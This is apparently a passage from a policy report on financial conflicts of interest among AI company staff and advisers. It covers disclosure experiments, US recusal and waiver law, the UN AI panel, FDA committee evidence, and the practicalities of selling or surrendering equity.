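Professional listeners can react strongly to a disclosed conflict of interest. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent about 500 American internists summaries of invented drug trials, and 269 replied. The summaries varied in the quality of the trial and in whether they listed a drug company, the government's National Institutes of Health, or no one as the funder. The medical news site MDedge reports that doctors were 36% less likely to say they would prescribe a drug after a low-quality trial than after a medium-quality one, and 32% less likely after an industry-funded trial than after one with no stated funder. Industry funding mattered almost as much as that drop in quality, and it made doctors less willing to prescribe even when the trial was of the highest quality.

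Doctors may discount industry studies too heavily. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed the medical evidence and found that industry sponsorship greatly raised the odds of a significant result in observational studies, but much less so in randomized trials. A doctor who applies the same discount to every industry study therefore probably trusts the randomized trials too little and the observational studies too much. Sah and Feiler (2020) use the term "disclosure penalty" for the trust that advisers lose by disclosing, which creates a risk that listeners will reject good advice.

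Other studies of professionals have found much smaller reactions:

- Dutch psychiatrists who read about a trial of an invented antipsychotic judged it about equally credible whether or not they knew that industry had paid for it, according to *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*.
- *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence that such statements had a large effect on general practitioners' confidence in a trial's conclusions.
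- John and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review*, worked with real reviewers of real manuscripts at a medical journal. Telling reviewers about the authors' conflicts did not change any of their quality ratings.

One possible reason for the difference is that Kesselheim's doctors paid more attention to the funder than they would at work. They knew the study's aim was to investigate how disclosure affects doctors' reading of research, according to *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the blog of NEJM, which published the study. Another is that John's reviewers had the whole manuscript, so they could judge the methods directly instead of relying on the authors' honesty.

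Barrios and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with academic economists and 1,500 American adults. Participants read a research finding, said how much they believed it, and then learned of a conflict of interest. Trust fell by 28% on average. For the economics findings, it fell by 34% among the public and 25% among leading economists. The percentages are rough because participants chose among phrases, which the researchers converted into numbers.

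The size of a fee had little effect on participants' trust. A $10,000 consulting fee reduced trust by 37%, and a $1 million fee reduced it by 44%. If members of Congress react the same way, they will treat a witness with $100,000 in stock much like one with $10 million, even if both disclose the amounts. A committee's staff could help by working out how much each witness stands to gain or lose from the bill.

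Control over data mattered more. Trust fell by 52% when a company supplied private data and kept the right to review the results, but rose by 12% when it gave up that right. An AI company that wants people to believe its safety tests might therefore gain more by letting outsiders publish results without its approval than by having its staff sell their shares.

Economists were also more forgiving of conflicts in their own field. When a paper on a trading strategy was by someone who had taken $1 million in consulting fees, trust fell by 36% among economists who study industries but only 15% among those who study finance. AI researchers who evaluate each other's advice may be similarly lenient. They know more than outsiders about how the work is done, but many also have friends at the companies or will later work there.

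### When disclosure improves advice

The coin-jar advisers could not avoid their conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested what happens when advisers can decline such a conflict. Their advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in and advised people who could see only a small corner of it. When advisers could not avoid the conflict, disclosure backfired as before, and the average exaggeration rose from 29 dots to 92.

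In the next experiment, advisers could choose between being paid for an accurate guess and being paid more for a high one. The share who chose the conflicted pay fell from 63% without disclosure to 33% when they knew they would have to disclose it. The average exaggeration fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of people who guessed within ten dots of the truth rose from 14% to 35%. Most advisers who turned down the conflicted pay gave ethical reasons.

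A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, added voluntary disclosure. The share of advisers who chose to have a conflict of interest was 39% with no disclosure, 23% with voluntary disclosure and 16% with mandatory disclosure. Voluntary disclosure had this effect in a setting where listeners were told if an adviser had chosen not to disclose. The House form doesn't ask about stock, so a congressional witness can leave it out without appearing to have refused to answer.

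AI company staff can avoid some of their conflict by selling vested shares, or by negotiating for more cash and less stock. But the advisers in the second experiment who turned down the conflict earned only about $1.50 less on average than those who accepted it, while a founder would have to give up billions. Evidence from medicine suggests disclosure may mainly discourage small conflicts. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research on American states that published drug companies' payments to doctors. Payments fell for doctors who had taken less than $100 and rose for those who had taken more.

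Advisers also behave better when they can be punished. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, paired 202 students as advisers and investors. Advisers gained if investors overestimated an asset's value, but investors could refuse to invest. Some investors could also pay to have an adviser fined for bad advice.

| | Average bias without fines | Average bias with fines |
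|---|---|---|
| Conflict hidden | 20 | 20 |
| Conflict disclosed | 15 | 10 |

Here disclosure alone did not make advice worse, perhaps because a suspicious investor could walk away. When investors could also use fines, bias was half its level when the conflict was hidden. Most of this reduction came from the threat of a fine, since only 15% of investors who knew about the conflict chose to use the fine. Investors still corrected far too little for the remaining bias, so they gained mainly from better advice.

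Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that encouraging results from disclosure experiments carry over to real life. They argue that the experiments make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. In Church and Kuang's experiment, for instance, anyone who chose to fine an adviser for bad advice could be sure the fine would apply. A committee, by contrast, may not learn for years whether a forecast about AI was wrong.

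Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reminds advisers of the norms of their setting. It reduced bias where the norm was to put clients first and increased it where the norm was self-interest. Among professional financial and medical advisers, it typically reduced bias.

It is unclear which norm an AI company witness would have in mind. A researcher describing a test may think of herself as a scientist who owes the audience an accurate account. A head of policy may feel that her duty is to the company, and disclosing her stock could reinforce her sense that everyone expects her to argue its case. The committee could encourage the first attitude by asking the witness for her professional judgment separately from the company's position.

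### Public trust in AI companies and scientists

Many Americans distrust AI companies before they hear about a speaker's equity. Tokenfeed's *Americans trust AI companies less than almost anything else* reports that only 15% of the 51,993 Americans Anthropic surveyed in late 2025 trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. But trusting a company to make decisions is different from believing what its staff say. Someone could want Anthropic to have no say in the law and still believe an Anthropic engineer who reports that a model failed a safety test.

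Not everyone trusts academics to begin with either. A 2025 study by Walter, Ophir and colleagues found that the public viewed AI scientists more negatively than scientists in general, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. A 2026 national survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison found partisan differences in how much people trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

The subject of a warning also affects how people respond to it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and warnings about human extinction had the least. If the public dismisses an executive's warning about extinction, the reason may therefore be the subject rather than the executive's stock.

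A fair test would have different speakers give the same warning. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) comes closest. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults read about AI risks in an experiment that varied the source among an AI company, scientists, the government, traditional media, popular science commentators and an AI. Zhang has released the raw data, which include how credible people found the information. Former employees were not among the sources. None of this work shows whether Jacob Coxon's warnings became more believable when he left Anthropic, or whether a current employee would be believed more if she sold her shares.

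### From the laboratory to a hearing

None of the disclosure experiments described here used legislators as listeners. The most important difference between those experiments and a hearing is that the committee already knows whom the witness works for. In the coin-jar experiment, people in the hidden condition did not know that their adviser gained from a high guess. An Anthropic executive's employer is printed next to her name, so revealing her stock as well would probably do both less harm and less good than the experiments suggest.

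Social pressure should be weaker at a hearing too. Members usually vote days or months later, without the witness beside them, and many enjoy disagreeing with witnesses in public. The lottery and ferry experiments are a better guide to a private meeting in which a company's researcher briefs a senator's aide and asks for a change to a bill. In either setting, it would be safer for the office's staff to disclose the speaker's stock than for the speaker to do it in person.

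The disclosure should also state that the committee requires it. Taha and Petrocelli, in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, found that people discounted advice more when the adviser said the law required the disclosure. Without that statement, listeners may take the disclosure as a sign of honesty. A witness who discloses more than the committee requires deserves some credit for candor, but only for the part she volunteered.

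Testimony from rivals should help a committee judge what a conflicted witness says, though less reliably than one might hope. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found in 2011 that people gave conflicted advice less weight when they also heard from an adviser without a conflict. Loewenstein and colleagues report that this seemed to work only when listeners heard both advisers at once, knew which one had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was biased. A hearing on AI often has no witness whom everyone accepts as unbiased. If a committee hears from Nvidia and Anthropic on chip controls, for example, both companies have a stake in the outcome, and the committee has to correct for bias in both accounts.

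Concern for her reputation may not be enough to restrain a repeat witness. Deck and Tracy found that disclosure could still make advice worse in a version of the coin-jar experiment with reputations. In the house-price experiment, each adviser kept the same partner for four rounds and both learned the true prices of some houses along the way, yet advisers with a disclosed conflict exaggerated more in every round. However, a policy career lasts much longer than four rounds, and the anonymous students had little to lose. Loewenstein and colleagues cite work by Koch and Schmidt suggesting that many rounds of feedback may teach listeners how to respond to disclosure. Congress rarely gets such feedback, but it could record each witness's forecasts and check them when she returns.

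## Advisory bodies and recusal

A member of an advisory body helps write the advice, while a witness at a hearing only gives evidence for the committee to consider, so the government has a stronger reason to ask the member for more than disclosure. It can require her to recuse herself, which means staying out of a decision because she has an interest in it. In the US, whether she must depends mainly on the type of seat she holds and how narrow the decision is.

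### Representatives and special government employees

A representative member of a federal advisory committee speaks openly for an outside group, such as a company, an industry or a union. She is not a government employee, so the ethics rules for federal employees don't apply to her. She can own any amount of stock in her company and vote for a recommendation that would raise its price. The main safeguard is that the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs most of these committees, requires a fair mix of viewpoints, so a chipmaker's representative might serve alongside a union's.

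A special government employee is a temporary federal official, often unpaid, whom an agency expects to work at most 130 days a year. The agency chooses her for her own judgment, and most federal conflict of interest law applies to her.

The same person could serve on an advisory body either as a representative or as a special government employee. OpenAI's head of policy would speak for OpenAI as a representative, but as a special government employee she would have to say what she thinks is best for the country.

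Agencies choose which label to use, and the representative label saves them paperwork. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, warned that some agencies were appointing people as representatives but using them as independent experts. A computer scientist who "represents" her field is normally an expert under the ethics rules, because a scientific field is not a group with a financial stake.

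### What section 208 forbids

The main restriction on special government employees is 18 U.S.C. § 208, which also covers regular officials. It bars them from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that affects their own finances, and giving advice counts as taking part. The ban also covers matters that affect the finances of the official's spouse, minor child, business partner, employer, or a prospective employer with whom the official is negotiating. An Anthropic employee who owned no stock would therefore still have a conflict in matters that affect the company's finances. Breaking the rule is a crime, and a willful violation carries up to five years in prison.

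Much depends on the term "particular matter," which the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines as a matter focused on specific people or "a discrete and identifiable class of persons." The definition excludes broad policy options directed at a large and diverse group. A rule can have a broad public purpose and still be a particular matter. A handout from the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees ethics in the executive branch, gives the example of trucking safety standards, which are meant to protect everyone on the road but regulate one industry. By the same reasoning, safety rules for the few companies that build frontier AI models would count as a particular matter, but a national plan for teaching AI in schools would not.

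According to an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, the ethics office had once advised that the ban covered even general policy deliberations if they would have a direct and predictable effect on the employee's finances. The later regulation is sensibly narrower, since almost every official owns something that depends on the wider economy, and a ban on discussing broad policy would exclude most of them.

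Particular matters either involve specific parties or are of general applicability, and the two types have different limits on how much stock an adviser may own. Office of Government Ethics (2006) guidance lists contracts, grants, licenses and investigations as examples of matters involving specific parties. Rulemaking is usually a matter of general applicability. The table shows how the rules would treat three tasks for an AI advisory committee.

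| Committee's task | Legal category | Listed stock a member may own and still take part |
|---|---|---|
| Advise on a contract to buy Claude | Specific parties | $15,000 |
| Recommend audit rules for frontier AI developers | General applicability | $25,000 in one affected company, $50,000 in all of them |
| Propose a national plan for AI in schools | Broad policy | Any amount |

These categories depend on how narrowly a decision is aimed, regardless of how much it could change the adviser's wealth. The Defense Department agreement that Anthropic announced in 2025 was worth up to $200 million, or about 0.3% of the company's annual revenue at its latest rate. An adviser with $1 million in Anthropic stock would have to stay out of a decision about such a contract, but she might be allowed to help design a national AI strategy that changed Anthropic's value by 10%, if the strategy affected enough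 of the economy.

### From the financial report to the waiver

A special government employee usually files a confidential financial report before she starts work. Unlike the House's form for witnesses, the report covers stock, but the public can't read it. The standard form lists assets without their values, so an ethics officer may have to ask for those. The officer then compares her holdings with the committee's agenda.

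The first question is whether her holdings are small enough to be exempt. The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the limit for matters with specific parties from $5,000 to $15,000. The limit appears to be unchanged, since an example elsewhere in the Code of Federal Regulations still used it in June 2026. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, it would cover 180 shares. The average employee's stake at listing was about 2,700 times the limit. The exemption applies only to publicly traded stock, so it would not cover even one share of OpenAI while the company remains private.

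Another exemption is more useful to AI company staff. A special government employee on an advisory committee may work on a matter of general applicability that affects her outside employer, provided it affects the employer only as one of a class. The exemption covers her job but not her stock in the employer, so the regulation treats equity as a more serious conflict than a salary. If a committee were drafting audit rules for all frontier developers, an Anthropic employee with no shares could take part, while a colleague with $1 million in shares would need a waiver.

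If no exemption applies, a committee member with a conflict of interest can recuse herself, which means she can't discuss the matter with the committee, draft text or vote. Recusal works well when the conflict affects few agenda items (say, one in ten). An AI executive on an AI committee might have to miss most of the meetings, and the committee would lose the knowledge it appointed her for.

The remaining option, short of selling the stock, is a waiver, which is official permission to take part despite the interest. Section 208 sets two different tests:

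- Any official can receive a waiver if her interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the integrity of her work.
- A special government employee on an advisory committee can also receive one if the need for her services outweighs the potential conflict. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Individual Waivers* requires the agency to certify this.

The test for advisory committees is much easier for a wealthy expert to pass, because it allows a waiver for a large interest if the government needs her enough. Under either test, the official responsible for appointing her decides whether to grant the waiver. For committees set up by the president, the White House counsel decides. Whoever grants the waiver therefore often works for the person who wanted the adviser, and has little reason to refuse.

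Members of the public can request a copy of a waiver, but the agency may redact parts of it. Raw Story's *Trump official's waiver sparks SEC ethics uproar* (2026) describes a waiver that let an investigator at the Securities and Exchange Commission keep stock in companies under investigation. The government had redacted the investigator's name.

### David Sacks's waivers

David Sacks became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 as a special government employee and kept his position at Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm he co-founded. The White House counsel gave him two waivers that year, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. Both relied on a finding that his remaining interests were not substantial enough to affect his work. This test is stricter than the one for members of advisory committees, and it applied because he was not acting as a committee member.

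According to the cryptocurrency waiver, Sacks and his firm had already disposed of more than $200 million in digital assets, at least $85 million of it his own. The AI waiver also described sales of AI holdings. But The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he still had 708 technology investments, including at least 449 in companies with ties to AI, and that the public versions of the waivers did not give the value of his remaining holdings. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules and that ethics officials had decided which kinds of AI investment he needed to sell.

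Applying the legal test requires knowing the value of his remaining stakes and their share of his wealth, since the regulations let officials consider both. The count of 449 doesn't show how large his conflict was, because a venture investor may own a very small share of each company, and the $200 million in sales doesn't show that the remaining stakes were small.

A financial interest can be large in dollars but small as a share of an adviser's wealth. Suppose an adviser worth $500 million keeps $5 million in AI companies. A policy that raises their value by 5% earns him $250,000, or only 0.05% of his wealth. An official who looks at the percentage would probably grant a waiver, while one who looks at the dollars might hesitate. The waiver should state both figures so that outsiders can check the judgment.

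A venture investor's interests also change after he receives a waiver. A software company in his portfolio may start selling AI, or his firm may invest in a new company. His waiver should therefore expire after a few months unless he updates his list of holdings.

### Three US advisory bodies

Congress created the National AI Advisory Committee in 2020 to advise the president, and Jack Clark of Anthropic was among its first members in 2022. The law called for people with AI expertise from universities, companies and nonprofits. That description fits special government employees better than representatives, even though several members worked for companies. The committee's first annual report, in 2023, covered subjects such as research funding, the workforce and international cooperation. Most of that is broad policy, so a member with a lot of stock could have worked on it without a waiver,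 but would have needed one to advise on rules for a handful of AI labs.

The Department of Homeland Security used a special legal power to exempt its 2024 AI board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, including its requirement for balanced membership. The chief executives on the board were there largely because of the companies they ran, which is typical of representatives. If the department had instead seated them as special government employees, they might not have qualified for the easier waiver, because section 208 limits it to committees under that act. In November 2024 the board endorsed a framework of voluntary responsibilities for AI developers, cloud companies and others. The Trump administration dismissed the members of the department's advisory committees two months later.

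A reader of the framework could easily see which companies had helped write it. The reader would have had more trouble telling whether a recommendation was the board's best judgment or the most the companies would accept, and a representative has no duty to disclose which it was.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks co-chairs, includes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Presidents have usually appointed the council's outside members as special government employees, a status that fits its job of giving expert advice. Huang's Nvidia stock is worth well over $100 billion, so his interest in chip exports is clearly substantial. If the council took up export rules for AI chips, he would have to recuse himself or rely on the easier waiver. He could probably take part without a waiver if the council discussed how to make American science more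 productive.

### Government AI testing institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute both want to hire people who have built the kinds of models they test, and many of those people own stock from their previous jobs.

At the US center, a researcher hired from Anthropic would normally be a regular federal employee. A test of Claude involves a specific company, so she couldn't work on it while she owned more than a trivial amount of Anthropic stock. She might also be barred from testing OpenAI's models if the results would directly affect Anthropic as a competitor. As a regular employee, she couldn't get the easier waiver, which is for advisory committee members. In practice she would have to sell her stock, and the government offers some tax relief on such sales.

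A former Anthropic employee who joins a federal agency may still have ties to old colleagues after she sells her stock. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Impartiality in Performing Official Duties* covers matters in which a reasonable person might question an employee's impartiality. For a year after she leaves Anthropic, she should generally stay out of matters that involve the company unless the agency authorizes her to take part. The period is two years if the company gave her a special payment worth more than $10,000 when she left. Letting her keep stock that she would otherwise have forfeited could count as such a payment.

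The UK rules give managers more discretion. Civil servants must declare any shares they could benefit through their official position and follow their department's instructions about keeping or selling them. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had put money into Anthropic, agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building the most general AI models before he took charge of the government's AI taskforce, which became the institute. This was stricter than recusal, and sensible, because a chair who stayed out of every discussion of the leading labs could hardly have run the taskforce.

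### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025 to summarize research on the technology's risks and benefits each year. Members serve in a personal capacity, so they resemble special government employees more than representatives. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires candidates to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and to keep disclosing them after appointment.

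The UN resolution on the AI panel sets no rule for recusal. It requires candidates to commit to taking a substantial part in meetings, drafting and reviewing, which would be difficult to combine with recusal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text. By contrast, the UN's climate and biodiversity panels each have a plenary of member states that decides their conflict of interest policies.

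In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the UN's AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Its *FAQ* gives its standing answer to doubts about the panel's independence: members must disclose their interests and serve in a personal capacity.

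A tie to a company's funder is usually a weaker interest than owning the company's stock. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, has a publicly known tie of this kind. He is co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI. Its early donors included Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round. If Anthropic's value doubles, Tallinn may have more to give away, but Bengio owns no more than before. The direction of any bias is also unclear, because a donor who worries about AI might welcome a report that hurts the companies. A donor who gave money to OpenAI when it was purely a charity may also own none of it.

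Such ties can still affect a panel's work. A scientist may avoid conclusions that would annoy a funder, and if many members depend on the same few donors, they may all focus on the same risks. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argues that the panel's first report put frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of harms from existing systems, which matches the research agendas of some prominent members. The paper objects that the report didn't explain how the panel chose what to prioritize. It doesn't question those members' integrity, and catastrophic risks may well deserve the space.

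As of July 2026, the panel had published no declarations of its members' interests, according to Tucker and colleagues. It named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy) but did not disclose how much each gave or on what conditions. The panel has needed outside money from the start. When a reporter asked how the UN could pay for it with no spare funds, Secretary-General António Guterres said there would be many possibilities of finding funding, according to a UN transcript.

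Tucker and colleagues compare three other bodies. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database, the World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and in reports, and the climate panel has a standing committee review its members' declarations in confidence. Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to publish full declarations and set up a committee with recusal rules. Publication would have helped in September, because readers could have compared Ahmed's findings with what the members had already declared.

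A rule about stock would not address every conflict of interest. For example, when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, Ukraine raised a possible conflict involving an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

The UN has also given company leaders, whose interests are at least obvious, their own forum. Its telecommunications agency helped convene the AI for Good Global Commission in 2026. Common Dreams, citing Axios, reported that the members include Clark and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the commission as pairing chief executives with heads of state.

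### Whether ties change votes

The best evidence comes from drug regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether a new drug is safe enough to approve. In 2014 the health policy researcher Genevieve Pham-Kanter published a study of 1,379 committee members, who cast 15,739 votes on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She compared members who had financial ties to the drug's maker with members who had no ties to any affected company.

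Her results are odds ratios, so 1.49 means the odds of a vote for the drug's maker were 49% higher. The table converts each ratio into a probability, assuming a member without ties would be equally likely to vote either way.

| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Chance of a vote for the maker | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% | – |
| Only to the maker | 1.49 | 60% | 0.03 |
| To the maker and its competitors | 1.16 | 54% | 0.48 |
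| Served on an advisory board for the maker only | 4.97 | 83% | 0.005 |

Members with ties only to a drug's maker favored the drug, while those who also had ties to competitors did not clearly differ from members with no ties. One explanation is that a doctor paid by several companies has less to gain from any one drug's success. The effect was largest for members who served on the maker's advisory board, but its exact size is less certain because they were only a subset of those with exclusive ties.

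The study doesn't prove that the ties caused the votes. A company may recruit doctors who already like its drugs and would have voted for them without the money. But the FDA had already screened these members and kept out some people with serious conflicts, so the link between ties and votes may be stronger without screening.

Most AI company staff resemble the members with exclusive ties, because their stock is mainly in one company. An investor with shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is more like a member with several ties, but that is reassuring only when the committee is choosing between companies. If the committee is deciding whether to regulate all of them, the investor's interests add up instead of canceling out.

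Peter Lurie and colleagues studied 221 FDA committee meetings held between 2001 and 2004 and reported in 2006 that 28% of the members and voting consultants had disclosed a conflict. In the meetings about particular drugs, removing the votes of those with conflicts would usually have made the result less favorable to the drug, but it would never have changed which side had the majority. This calculation leaves out any influence the conflicted members had on their colleagues. That influence probably matters more on an AI panel that writes a joint report, because one persuasive member can shape text that everyone signs.

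### The shortage of experts

Some people object that strict rules would leave committees with nobody who understands the newest AI. Only the labs' staff have worked with unreleased models and seen the failed tests. Many of the most knowledgeable academics and officials used to work at a lab and may still own its stock.

Some evidence supports this objection. A 2007 study commissioned by the FDA found that committee members with waivers scored higher on measures of expertise than members who didn't need one, which makes sense because companies also want to hire the best experts. In September 2026 the Federal Trade Commission abolished an extra ethics clearance for former employees, partly because it had discouraged economists and technologists from joining (*Rules of Practice*, 2026). The clearance concerned their later jobs, not their shares, but its effect suggests that specialists with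 good alternatives avoid agencies with unusually strict rules. Requiring researchers to sell millions of dollars' worth of stock to attend four meetings a year would probably deter more specialists.

However, many people want these seats. The UN panel drew more than 2,600 applications for 40 places. The European Union also thinks it can find qualified people outside the companies. Under a regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), experts on its scientific panel for AI should be independent of any AI provider.

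Even in a large pool of applicants, few may know what is happening inside the labs. Tucker and colleagues note that the UN panel's report warned about companies assessing their own systems and then relied heavily on evidence from developers. Keeping lab employees off a committee therefore doesn't free it from their influence, because it may still have to use their data.

A committee can use most of what conflicted experts know and keep its independence if it lets them speak but not decide. The World Health Organization's cancer agency does this when it judges whether a substance causes cancer. It may invite a specialist with a conflict of interest to share what she knows, but she can't chair the meeting, draft the text that describes the evidence or take part in the final evaluation.

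The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that the UN panel's central committee have no members with direct ties to industry or government. Companies would have advised through a separate council. Each working group of 15 to 20 experts could have included at most three with industry ties, enough to correct technical mistakes but too few to outvote the rest.

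### A graded rule

Auditors of AI companies also need to understand the labs without depending on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes different rules for different roles. Lead auditors should own no equity in the company they audit, while others on the team may own some if they disclose it. The strictest rule therefore applies to the person with the most control over the conclusion, while a specialist who spends two days checking a biological weapons test can keep her shares if she discloses them.

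The paper has more than forty authors from universities, auditing groups and elsewhere, though being listed doesn't mean endorsing every claim. It recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors. An auditing firm that owns no shares in its client still wants to be hired again, so the paper also calls for new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

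An AI advisory committee could adopt a similar rule. Its chair and the people who draft its recommendations would own no stock in any company the recommendations affect. Other members could keep their stock, publish its approximate value, and stay out of decisions about their own company and its direct rivals. Clark could then present Anthropic's test results and answer the committee's questions, but someone else would write the recommendation.

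This would be stricter than current US law because it would cover broad policy as well as particular matters, but more lenient because an ordinary member with $1 million in stock could help discuss an industry-wide audit rule without a waiver. Congress would have to change section 208 to allow the more lenient part, but a committee could impose the stricter part on its own chair and drafters now.

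## Selling, surrendering or capping equity

A rule that an advisory committee's chair must own no AI stock works only if she can sell or otherwise get rid of the stock she has. This is called divestment, and it goes further than disclosure or recusal because it changes what she stands to gain.

Selling also changes how much weight a listener should give an employee's statements. If the stock explains the whole difference between the employee and the professor in the earlier example, an employee who sells becomes as convincing as the professor. When she calls a model safe, the committee's confidence that it is safe would rise to 82% instead of 58%. When she warns that a model is unsafe, the committee's confidence that it is unsafe would rise to 89% instead of 94%, because she no longer holds stock that her warning could devalue. The committee would be better off overall, though her salary,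 her loyalties and her belief in the company's mission could still bias her.

### What stops staff from selling

For a current employee, the main obstacle to selling her equity is often unvested stock. Suppose she received a $4 million grant that vests over four years. After a year she can sell $1 million of it, but her wealth still depends on the other $3 million. Even if she sells each installment as it vests, her employer will probably give her new grants before the old one has fully vested.

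Staff at a private company usually need its permission to transfer vested shares, so most wait for a tender offer. In late 2024 OpenAI arranged for the Japanese investor SoftBank to buy shares from roughly 400 current and former employees at $210 a share, Fortune reported. Such sales also limit how much each person can sell. The limit at OpenAI's October 2025 sale was $30 million.

At a listed company, staff can usually sell shares only in trading windows after earnings reports, and never while they know important information that the public doesn't. Policy staff often have such information, such as news of an unannounced government contract. They can avoid much of this problem with a trading plan that fixes the dates and amounts of sales in advance. Under US rules, most employees must wait 30 days before the first sale under a plan, and directors and officers at least 90. A head of policy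 who expects to testify in the spring could set up a plan in the winter and show it to the committee.

After a listing, the lockup adds to these limits. At Anthropic it lasts up to 180 days from the November 18 prospectus for most holders (until May 17, 2027) and up to 365 days for the cofounders. According to Canelakes, either period can end sooner after certain earnings reports, and some of the cofounders' shares may become available around the 180-day mark.

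The first-day release for staff was also limited, despite the figure of 315 million shares. The draft terms in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) capped it at 10% of the locked-up securities belonging to non-founder directors, officers, staff and consultants, so on average they had to keep at least 90% of their stakes that day. Many employees can't sell or even give away most of their shares until spring, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Lockups also commonly forbid hedges, such as buying an option that pays out if the share price falls.

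### Tax relief and blind trusts

An official who has to sell stock that has risen a lot may face a large tax bill. A certificate of divestiture from the Office of Government Ethics lets her postpone the tax if she moves the proceeds into Treasury securities or diversified funds within 60 days. Suppose a researcher joins the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with $5 million in Anthropic shares that cost her $1 million. At a 20% tax rate, she would owe $800,000 on the sale. With a certificate, she would owe nothing until she sold the new investments.

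The U.S. Code's *Sale of property to comply with conflict-of-interest requirements* limits certificates of divestiture to regular executive branch officials and judges, along with their spouses and dependent children, and explicitly excludes special government employees. Without this exclusion, a founder could postpone tax on a fortune by joining a committee for a few days a year. But it also makes selling more expensive for the outside experts who sit on advisory committees, which gives them more reason to prefer a waiver.

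Even regular officials who come from AI companies may get less tax relief than they expect. Certificates cover only capital gains. In one example in the Code of Federal Regulations, a Commerce Department employee can't get a certificate for stock he acquired through options because his gain is taxed as ordinary income. Restricted stock units are also taxed as pay when they turn into shares, so a certificate helps only with gains after that date. Officials must also obtain the certificate before selling.

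Selling can also mean missing later gains. David Sacks, who as a special government employee could not use a certificate of divestiture, said on a podcast that he had sold his stakes in Groq, a chip company, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and that xAI's valuation had then risen significantly, Finviz reports. Divestment is meant to remove the chance of such gains, because if he had kept his xAI shares, he would have profited from any policy that helped the company.

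Some officials instead put their assets in a blind trust, where an independent trustee manages them without telling the owner what the trust holds. A trust that starts with one stock does little at first to remove a conflict of interest, because the owner knows what is in it. Under federal ethics rules, the owner still has a conflict over the original stock until the trustee reports that it is gone or worth less than $1,000. The trust becomes blind only as the trustee sells the shares and buys other assets. With a stake the size of Jack Clark's, that could take years, and the lockup would also apply to the trustee.

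### Giving the stock up

An employee who can't find a buyer for her stock may still be able to surrender it for nothing. Dan Hendrycks surrendered his stock in Gray Swan, an AI security company he had co-founded, in July 2024, during the dispute over California's SB 1047. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill. That month the news site Pirate Wires described Gray Swan as an AI safety compliance company and suggested that he had a significant conflict of interest. Critics argued that a bill requiring audits would bring such a company customers.

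Gray Swan (2024) responded on July 25 that it had no position on the bill, was not an auditing company and would not design products to meet the bill's audit requirements. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his whole stake, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict," and stay on as an unpaid adviser.

Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, valued the stake at about $20 million and wrote that Hendrycks had gained a reputation for being incorruptible. The figure is rough because Gray Swan had just launched. If it is right and the bill would have raised the company's value by 10%, Hendrycks gave up $20 million to remove a possible gain of $2 million.

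No prominent critic appears to have withdrawn the charge after he gave up his stock, and Fortune (2024) was still recounting it in November, after Governor Newsom had vetoed the bill. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected to the praise for him. Pirate Wires had also pointed to about $10 million in grants that his center had received from Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned about AI risk, which giving up stock did not affect.

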